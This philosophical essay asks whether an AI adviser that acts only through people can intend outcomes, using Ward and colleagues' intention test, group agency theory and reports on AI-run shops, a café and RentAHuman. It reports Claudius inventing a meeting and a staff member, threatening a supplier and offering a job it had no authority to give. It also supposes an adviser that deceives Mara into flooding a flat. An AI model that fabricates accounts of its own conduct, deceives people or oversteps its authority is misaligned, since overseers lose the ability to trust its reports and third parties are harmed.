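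By this rule, Mara cools the boiler when she opens valve B knowing what it does. The adviser only gave her a reason to open it, and Hart and Honoré distinguish giving someone a reason from causing an event, as a spark causes a fire. The adviser could bypass her judgement, though. If it threatened to report the puddle under the pump to the landlord, her act would be less free, and if it falsely said that the tank was about to burst, she would have no time to deliberate. Or suppose it wants flat 3 to flood and tells her that the plumber has put the radiator back, so she opens the valve willingly without knowing that she is flooding a flat. Most people would say that the adviser flooded it through her, as Anscombe's man poisons people who don't know what they are drinking.

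It follows, oddly, that the adviser is more clearly responsible for what happens when it lies to Mara than when it tells her the truth. But Hart and Honoré were asking who caused an outcome, and someone can intend an outcome without causing it in their sense. On their account, a man who pays a killer doesn't cause the death, because the killer acts freely. He is still guilty of murder under English law for arranging the death, and he clearly intended it.

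### A test of what the asking is for

Ward and colleagues propose a definition that could help show what the adviser intends. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would be just as good for the agent, were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In their example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, since she would no longer want to water them if they were sure to grow anyway.

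Suppose a safe boiler is worth 10 to the adviser and an unsafe one is worth 0. Writing to Mara subtracts 1, because she dislikes messages in the evening. She complies with probability 0.8, and the boiler stays unsafe if nobody asks her. Asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, compared with 0 for staying silent.

| What we guarantee | Value of asking | Value of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 0 |
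| The boiler is safe | 9 | 10 |
| The boiler is safe whenever Mara would have complied | 7 | 8 |
| Mara is tired | 7 | 0 |

The adviser asks, but it would stay silent if safety were guaranteed, so it asks in order to secure safety. The definition compares the value of silence with the guarantee (10) to the value of asking without it (7). Ward and colleagues also give a formal version, which guarantees safety only in the circumstances where asking would have secured it. Silence is then worth 8, which is still more than 7, so the adviser intends safety under this version too.

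The last row concerns a side effect. Opening the valve means Mara has to climb back up the cellar stairs, which tires her. If she were going to be tired anyway, the adviser would still ask her to open it, because otherwise the boiler would stay unsafe. So the adviser doesn't intend to tire her, even if it knows that its request will.

We can also guarantee that Mara will open valve B. The boiler would then be safe, and the adviser would have no reason to write. So by this definition the adviser intends her to open the valve, as a means to a safe boiler. Similarly, Ward and colleagues say that a robot that fetches coffee intends each necessary step, including getting the beans. The definition doesn't require an intended action to be the agent's own, but they prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, in its own view of the world, its decision is a cause of that outcome.

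Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, mostly with outcomes that depended on the user. They told it to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It dropped the hint if the user had already suggested a banana, but kept it if the user had suggested an apple. In another version, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", so GPT-4 tried to get the user to say "monkey" first.

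In a more serious example, a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had intended him to seek help. These demonstrations used a handful of prompts, so they don't show how consistently the model behaved.

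One result is hard to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The test works only if we can fix one outcome without changing anything else that matters, but adding a sentence to a prompt often changes other things that matter too.

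This problem is worse for Mara's adviser. To test a program that played the video game CoinRun, researchers moved the coin from its usual place at the right-hand end of the level to directly in front of the program's character. The character still ran to the end, so the program hadn't been running there to get the coin. But nobody can test the adviser just by cooling the boiler, because the adviser won't know that the water has cooled until someone tells it. If Mara reports that the boiler is safe, an adviser that wants a safe boiler will fall silent, and so will one that only wants a reassuring message.

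These two advisers may also respond differently if Mara writes that the needle is stuck at 79. An adviser that only wanted a good reading will have nothing left to ask for, but one that wanted cool water might still ask her to open the valve.

### What happens when Mara says no

A thermostat also passes the test, since it would leave the boiler off if the room were sure to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition applies to a very broad range of systems, but say it suits a system better the more closely that system resembles a rational agent. The test detects the goal with which something acts, which is intention in Velleman's looser sense. To see whether the adviser has settled on cooling the boiler, we have to watch its behaviour for longer.

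Suppose Mara answers "can't, radiator's off in flat 3". If the adviser has settled on cooling the boiler, it will look for another way and ask about the burner. It will ask her to send a new reading in twenty minutes. If the reading is still 88, it will find out whether she reached the burner before suggesting anything else. It will stop when the water has cooled or she says an engineer has taken over.

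Unlike a jammed valve, a person can refuse for a reason. The adviser can ask Mara what worries her, give her better reasons, or press her until she gives in, and its choice is evidence of what it intends. If it keeps arguing for valve B after she has turned off the burner and the water has cooled, it seems to want her to obey.

One evening of sensible replies would be weak evidence of intention. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) notes that language models may change their behaviour for arbitrary reasons, such as incidental features of a prompt. He suggests that we might more readily ascribe agency to systems that adapt robustly in many environments to achieve coherent goals. The adviser should therefore look for another way to achieve its goal when Mara refuses, whatever her tone or language. It also needs some record of what it was trying to do, such as the notes that the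 shop-running agent in Anthropic's Project Vend could keep.

### An intention held by two

Perhaps Mara and the adviser share the intention to cool the boiler. Velleman gives the example of two people lifting a heavy sofa. Neither can settle whether it will leave the floor, since each controls only one end. He thinks each can intend to lift on condition that the other does too, and that these two conditional commitments together make one shared intention. Roth objects that if each person's intention depends on the other's, neither has settled anything, and the sofa might stay on the floor.

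In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier also treats a person and a language model as one agent, under the person's supervision. She argues that a model such as ChatGPT produces meaningful text only together with a user who chooses the prompt and checks the result. This account fits Mara quite well, since she starts each exchange and decides what to do with the answer. It fits less well if the adviser asks for readings she hadn't thought of and she types whatever it requests.

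Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, deny that an AI system can share an intention. In their example, a sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know the captain's whole plan, but he can still act intentionally as part of the crew because he can defer to someone who does. Mara might similarly turn a valve without knowing why and leave the explanation to the adviser. Zhang and Varshney would say she has nobody to defer to, because an AI system has no consciousness and can only simulate giving reasons. They largely assume this, so someone who thinks belief doesn't require consciousness has little reason to accept their conclusion.

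### Companies, states and the people who act for them

Companies and states act only through people. When a company takes a lease, a director signs it, and states need people to sign treaties and fight wars. If such organisations have intentions, then it must be possible to intend what only other people can do.

People who act for an organisation needn't share its aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives the example of a graduate student who does rocket research because the United States is funding physics to win the space race. The student cares about a career and a mortgage, not beating the Soviet Union. But we can't credit every group with intentions. Roth points out that buyers and sellers together set a market price without anyone aiming at it.

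Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups have beliefs and intentions of their own. One of their main arguments is based on majority voting. Suppose the residents of another block own their boiler, and Ana, Ben and Cleo decide on repairs. They agree to replace a valve if and only if it is faulty, a new one would stop the overheating, and they can afford it.

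| | Is it faulty? | Would a new one help? | Can we afford it? | Should we replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cleo | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each resident's opinions are consistent, but the majority opinions contradict the rule that all three accept. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group opinions if it accepts any consistent individual opinions and treats all members and all questions alike. The residents could avoid contradiction by voting only on the three reasons and drawing the conclusion from the results, but they would then buy a valve that none of them thinks they should buy. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes can't simply be its members' attitudes on the same questions added together.

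In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List argues that such groups and AI systems can both be artificial agents, and that they differ mainly in that groups are made of people and procedures while AI systems are made of electronic hardware. The residents' group will need a plumber's hands to replace the valve, so anyone who credits the group with an intention to replace it can't deny one to the adviser merely because the adviser needs Mara's hands.

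### Acting by proxy

If the group's secretary orders the new valve, we say the group has ordered it. In 1979 David Copp called this a *secondary action*, one we attribute to an agent because of what another agent did. Individuals perform such actions too, as when a sleeping client settles a case through her lawyer. Ludwig's *Proxy Agency in Collective Action* (2014) uses socially accepted roles to explain *proxy action*, in which one agent's act counts as another's. A company's spokesman can make its announcement because the relevant people have given him that role and accept that his words count as the company's. On Ludwig's account, this doesn't require the company to have a mind of its own.

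Mara is not the adviser's proxy. If her opening the valve counts as anyone else's act, it counts as her landlord's, since he employs her. The adviser might be the landlord's proxy, for example if he authorises it to order parts on his account. Someone who accepts an errand from an AI agent on RentAHuman comes closer to being the agent's proxy, although he may be acting for the agent's owner instead.

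But proxy action matters more to who did something than to who intended it. The father intended the boy to tidy his room, even though the boy wasn't acting as the father's proxy.

Manuel Velasquez would deny that companies provide any precedent. In *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983), he argues that an act belongs to whoever forms the intention and carries it out with a body under their direct control. A company has no such body, and its members form their own intentions and move their own hands, so he thinks they alone are responsible for what it does. By the same reasoning, cooling the boiler is entirely Mara's act.

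The residents' vote partly answers Velasquez. The secretary intends to place the order, but the conclusion that they should buy a new valve came from the group's procedure, not from any member's own opinion. Velasquez could reply that the procedure produces only a result, and that there is no intention until the secretary decides to do her job. Whether the group's conclusion is an intention then depends on what one thinks an intention is, as it does for the adviser.

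Pettit responds to the point about bodies with the example of water boiling in a closed flask. The flask cracks when a particular molecule hits a weak spot. But the water's temperature also explains the crack, because at that temperature some molecule was almost certain to hit the glass hard enough. In the same way, a company's decision explains why an order went out, even though a particular clerk sent it, because another clerk would have sent it if she had been ill.

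This works better for a company with many clerks than for a cellar with one caretaker. If Mara refuses, nobody else will open the valve. But suppose the adviser could ask three people in turn, each with an independent 0.8 probability of agreeing. The chance that all three would refuse is 0.2³, or 0.008, so the valve would almost certainly open. An adviser with enough people to ask could therefore come close to meeting the settling condition without controlling any of them. The argument fails if they all have the same good reason to refuse, such as the missing radiator in flat 3.

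### Who does the thinking

Companies and states differ from the adviser because their members think for them as well as act for them. The residents' group has an opinion of the valve only because Ana, Ben and Cleo have opinions and a rule for combining them. Mara gives the adviser information and may do what it asks, but she carries out none of the steps between her message and its reply. So the example of organisations supports the claim that an agent can intend what only other people can do, but it doesn't help to show that the adviser is an agent, because all the thinking in an organisation could belong to its members.

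This difference can count for or against the view that the adviser has intentions. The adviser isn't a group, so it avoids the objections of Searle, who calls talk of group minds "at best mysterious", and of other philosophers who share his doubts and believe that only individuals have minds. But someone might think that the residents' group has intentions only because its members understand what they are voting for. They could then accept that the group intends to replace the valve and still deny that the adviser intends anything.

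## How such systems behave and how observers describe them

A few small businesses set up since 2025 leave most decisions to an AI agent and use people mainly for physical tasks. Their records show how these agents treat the people they depend on, including people who mislead them or don't turn up.

### A shop with borrowed hands

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent's instructions made it the owner of the machine and tasked it with earning a profit. The agent could have people at Andon Labs restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee, and could ask them questions for free.

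The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock and what to charge. It could search the web and change the checkout prices without help, but it needed people to look inside the fridge and tell it about delays. Some of its information was deliberately false. Its instructions described its messages to customers as email, but they went through the chat service Slack, and the wholesaler it ordered from was really Andon Labs.

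The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. After an employee asked why it gave a staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. If an intention is a commitment that isn't readily reconsidered, as Bratman says, the announcement is poor evidence that Claudius intended to abolish the codes.

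On 31 March 2025 Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon, to sign its contract. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything, and Claudius tried to email Anthropic's security team several times. In its notes it then described a meeting with that team that never took place, at which it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to think it was human as an April Fool's joke. After that it went back to running the shop.

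Anthropic doesn't know what caused this episode. The promise to deliver is an unusual test of the view that someone can intend to do something only if they think they can settle whether it happens. If Claudius believed it had legs, it could have intended to deliver the goods, just as someone who has forgotten that his car is at the garage can intend to drive to work. But it may only have been continuing a story about a human shopkeeper, as Anthropic suggests by describing the episode as roleplay. A message about a blazer fits both explanations. Planning a route or asking where the customers sat would have been better evidence of an intention.

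The invented meeting also shows a weakness in relying on an agent's notes. Claudius wrote its own records, and it used one to support its claim about a meeting that never happened.

### Better procedures, same trust

In the second phase, newer Claude models ran the shop with a web browser, customer records and a display of what each item had cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business spread to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. Claudius could not pay suppliers, so a person had to approve every purchase.

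It remained too ready to believe what people told it. During a vote on a name for a second agent, which was to act as its manager, one employee said that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". He or she offered no evidence, but Claudius accepted the claim. It should have treated this as one report about many votes, since nobody else had confirmed it. (The adviser would make a similar mistake if it counted the tenant's copy of Mara's notice as a second alarm.)

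Another employee reported seeing people take things from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, though it had no way of finding out who they were. It then offered the employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. The offer was sensible in one respect, because Claudius couldn't guard the fridge itself and looked for someone who could. But it had no authority to employ anyone, and it dropped the plan when another employee pointed that out.

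### A store and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and décor. According to blooloop, it found painters online and gave them instructions by telephone. It could see the shop through security cameras, so it depended on people far more for physical work than for information. Luna hired two employees, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

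SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the founders helped with the lease and the permits. Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day, then contacted its new employees and got one to come in at the last minute. One would expect an agent that had decided to open the shop to fix the problem like this, although Luna had also caused it.

Luna handled a worker's repeated lateness less well. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but it lost track of the policy and took no further action. Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissing the worker, and people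 at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

The policy was stored as text throughout, but for much of that time it did not influence what Luna did. Dennett warned against treating a sentence stored in the head as a belief, and the same warning applies to intentions. After the lab raised the matter, Luna reached a decision consistent with the policy. This is some evidence that Luna could reason about the worker, but the lab chose when to ask and had final authority over the decision.

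Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website, describes a more independent agent. The post is written in Luna's voice and says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and consults "the Board" when tools break or the strategy is unclear. It may well be accurate about stock orders, but Claudius's imaginary meeting is a reason to check an agent's account of its own conduct against other records.

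Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026. Its manager is Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini model, and human baristas make the coffee. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of the first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put these and other purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

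Mona had plenty of information from text about what cafés buy, but only someone in the building could tell it that this café had no stove, and nobody did until the eggs arrived. Once told, Mona gave up on the stove and looked for another way to cook the eggs, as an agent would if it had settled on using them. Its second plan also failed, because it didn't know enough about ovens.

Mona also applied to the police for permission to put seats outside, and enclosed its own sketch of a street it had never seen. The police sent the application back for revision. Mona submitted the form itself, so the problem was not that a person refused to act for it. No one had described the street to it, and it made the street up instead of asking one of the baristas. Willison objects to experiments that take up the time of officials and suppliers who never agreed to take part.

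Neither business has shown that it can cover its costs. The café had taken in more than $5,700 by early May and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). The headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), from September, describes Andon Market as having no customers and losing money fast. Poor results are weak evidence against the claim that the agents have intentions, and weaker than the forgotten policy, because people with firm intentions often run failing shops.

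### Who is hiring on RentAHuman

Andon Labs' workers know that an agent directs them. It is harder to tell who is giving the orders on RentAHuman, the website where agents can hire people for errands. The site advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people offering to work, listing over 100 countries, but this figure does not show how many have finished a job. In February 2026 the homepage also claimed 12,049 "total bounties" (bounties are advertised tasks). *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found only 303 active bounties on 20 February and concluded that the larger number probably counted every place for a worker ever offered.

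Of those 303 listings, 99 came through channels meant for software rather than through the ordinary web page. Pérez Colomé reports a later count by the researcher Iman YeckehZaare that gives a lower share. Of 779 listings, 676 were labelled "human", 72 were labelled as an agent or bot, and 31 were labelled "other". The first count measures how listings were posted and the second how they were labelled, but neither shows who chose the task. A person can post a job through a program, and nobody outside the site can verify the labels. The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, agrees that people who run or use agents post most of the listings.

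People do complete some of the jobs, though the following cases don't show how often. Pérez Colomé describes a worker who earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job." The client was an artist, Peter Weiler, who wanted to try out the site. In Porto somebody accepted €9 to walk in slow circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and record a video, without learning why. The Decoder wrote at the launch that the site was probably a gimmick, although some of its examples fit the idea of hiring a reporter well. One group of agents offered $5 for photographs of things that an AI would find "fascinating or confusing".

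An agent that hires someone it can't see also needs to know whether the work was done. RentAHuman tells clients to ask for proof and to release the payment after reviewing it. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined what listings demanded on 31 May 2026. Two people coded each listing for 11 kinds of evidence, for repeated checks and for physical action, and a third settled their disagreements. To prove they did a job, workers may have to reveal their location or post from a personal account, which the advertised price doesn't show. The worker then both does the job and reports on it, as Mara does when she turns a valve and types the new reading.

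In one widely reported job, an agent supposedly hired a man from Mexico to release a captive lobster into the sea. Antena 3's *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni* (2026), a Romanian news report, says that people supervised the whole process. The supervisors credited the agent with most of the decisions, including the choice of worker from dozens of applicants, but they had to tell it what the photographs and videos showed. Afterwards the system showed that the man had been paid, but he said he had received nothing for two days' work. An agent in this position would have to find out whether the record or the man was wrong, and rechecking the record wouldn't help.

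Rogers, a WIRED reporter, tried the site as a worker. According to Futurism, he accepted $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic, discovered that the delivery was a marketing stunt for an AI company, and ignored the agent's next message. By the following day, the agent had written to him repeatedly. Persistence is one mark of an intention, but a simple timer could also have kept sending reminders. It would have been easier to believe that the agent intended to get the flowers delivered if it had asked what was wrong or found another courier.

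### Help in the laboratory

Scientists who work with a language model can also end up observing and acting on its behalf, and then it may be unclear who made a discovery. In September 2026 Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, then reported that a group in Copenhagen objected, saying it had studied the enzyme system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

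If that is right, the group was Claude's reporter, and how much credit Claude deserves depends on how far its conclusions went beyond what the group had told it. Comparing the messages each sent the other would help settle this. Whether Claude had beliefs about the enzyme is a separate question. A student who learns of a discovery from her supervisor has beliefs about it even though she didn't make the discovery, and the same might in principle be true of an AI system.

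A model may also give good instructions to someone who can't carry them out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices. Some could use language models while attempting a series of laboratory tasks, and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the first group and 7% of the second completed the whole series, a difference that could easily be chance. The group with models did somewhat better on most of the separate tasks, so the trial doesn't show that the help was useless. The models used are also now more than a year old.

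One explanation is that the models had the necessary knowledge but the novices lacked the manual skill. Another is that the models lacked the kind of knowledge that people rarely write down, such as how a step feels when it is going well. Novices also report poorly, because they don't mention mistakes they don't recognise. A caretaker on his first day would type 88 because he wouldn't know, as Mara does, that her gauge sticks in cold weather.

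### A program with a human face

Newspapers credited Luna with firing a worker, although the lab had prompted the decision and carried it out. Passers-by in Budapest read that an AI had hired the man with the sign, but an artist had hired him. In both cases observers could see little of what had happened when they judged who was responsible for an action. The psychologists Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie had studied this problem a decade earlier by putting a person between the program and the observer.

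*A truly human interface* (2015) describes an *echoborg*, the combination of a chatbot and a person who hears its words through an earpiece and repeats them aloud as their own side of a conversation. The speaker doesn't need to add anything and so acts as a conduit. This reverses the arrangement in the chess-playing Turk, in which a hidden person chose a machine's moves.

Corti and Gillespie ran three experiments, each comparing people who met an echoborg with people who read a chatbot's replies on a screen. In the first, participants knew they were taking part in a Turing test. The human speaker didn't make the chatbot more likely to pass, but participants who met an echoborg rated it as more humanlike. In the second, participants had to decide whether the other party's words came from a chatbot or from a person pretending to be one. Those who met an echoborg were more likely to think someone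 was pretending. In the third, nobody told the participants that a program was involved. The vast majority of those who met an echoborg didn't suspect anything robotic, unlike those who used a screen.

The same sort of program chose the words throughout, so the difference came from the body that delivered them and from what participants expected of it. In the second experiment, which is the most telling, a strange answer ought to have suggested a machine, but participants facing a person could explain it as an intention to deceive. That person did have a mind, but had not chosen the words. If Mara read the adviser's messages aloud to the tenants, they would probably credit her with the plan for valve B.

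Current models are much more capable than the chatbots of 2015, and they can seem to have minds even without a human face. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, knowing that one is talking to a computer may not prevent this impression. Much simpler things can also produce it. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched an animation of moving triangles and circles described a chase, a fight and an escape. In the 1960s, users of ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, thought it understood them.

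Cappelen and Dever think language models differ from ELIZA because the impression of talking to an agent quickly wears off with ELIZA but lasts with a model. The review doubts that this shows much, because models can become less accurate in long conversations, and even consistent performance might only produce a stronger illusion. This is a fair warning about impressions, but it doesn't apply equally to every kind of consistency. An adviser that keeps track of a stuck needle across several evenings is doing something ELIZA couldn't do, regardless of the impression it gives.

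How people describe a robot also depends on their own background. The review describes work by Spatola and colleagues, who showed people encounters between humans and robots and asked how plausible various interpretations were. Stronger animistic beliefs, such as the belief that objects can have a spirit, went with crediting the robot with thought but not emotion among East Asian participants, and with emotion but not thought among Western participants. The robots' behaviour can't explain this difference, because both groups watched the same encounters.

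De Santis and Rizzi (2025) propose the term *noosemia* for the experience of sensing a mind behind a model's words. They state that the term describes what users attribute to the system, not what the system has. They think the experience arises from fluent language combined with the user's inability to see how the system produces it, and they call the fading of the impression *a-noosemia*. Their account, which they don't test, draws partly on personal experience, including one author's surprise at his first conversation with ChatGPT in 2022.

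In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked 410 people to rate a model's mental capacities, then let them revise their answers to a task after seeing the model's advice. People who rated the model as more intelligent took more of its advice, but those who credited it with more feeling or consciousness did not. This matters for a system that acts only through people, because their opinion of its mind can affect what it brings about, even if that opinion is wrong. If Mara thinks the adviser is clever, she may be more willing to open the valve.

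Attributions may still be correct, and they can also be judged by how well they predict behaviour, as Dennett recommends. Someone who expected Claudius to try to make money, as its owners had told it to, would have wrongly predicted that it would take $100 for the Irn-Bru and keep its prices above cost. The staff who kept asking for discounts treated it as something that wanted to please them, which predicted its behaviour better. Anthropic similarly traced many of the shop's problems to the models' training to be helpful.

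An interpretationist would say that pleasing customers was therefore closer to Claudius's real goal than profit was. But the staff's success doesn't establish that Claudius had any goal, since they might have just learned which messages produced discounts. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to predict what Claudius would do in a new kind of situation, where the old messages were no guide. One such situation arose when someone reported thefts and Claudius offered to hire that person to stop them. Neither a wish to please nor a wish for profit predicts that offer very well.
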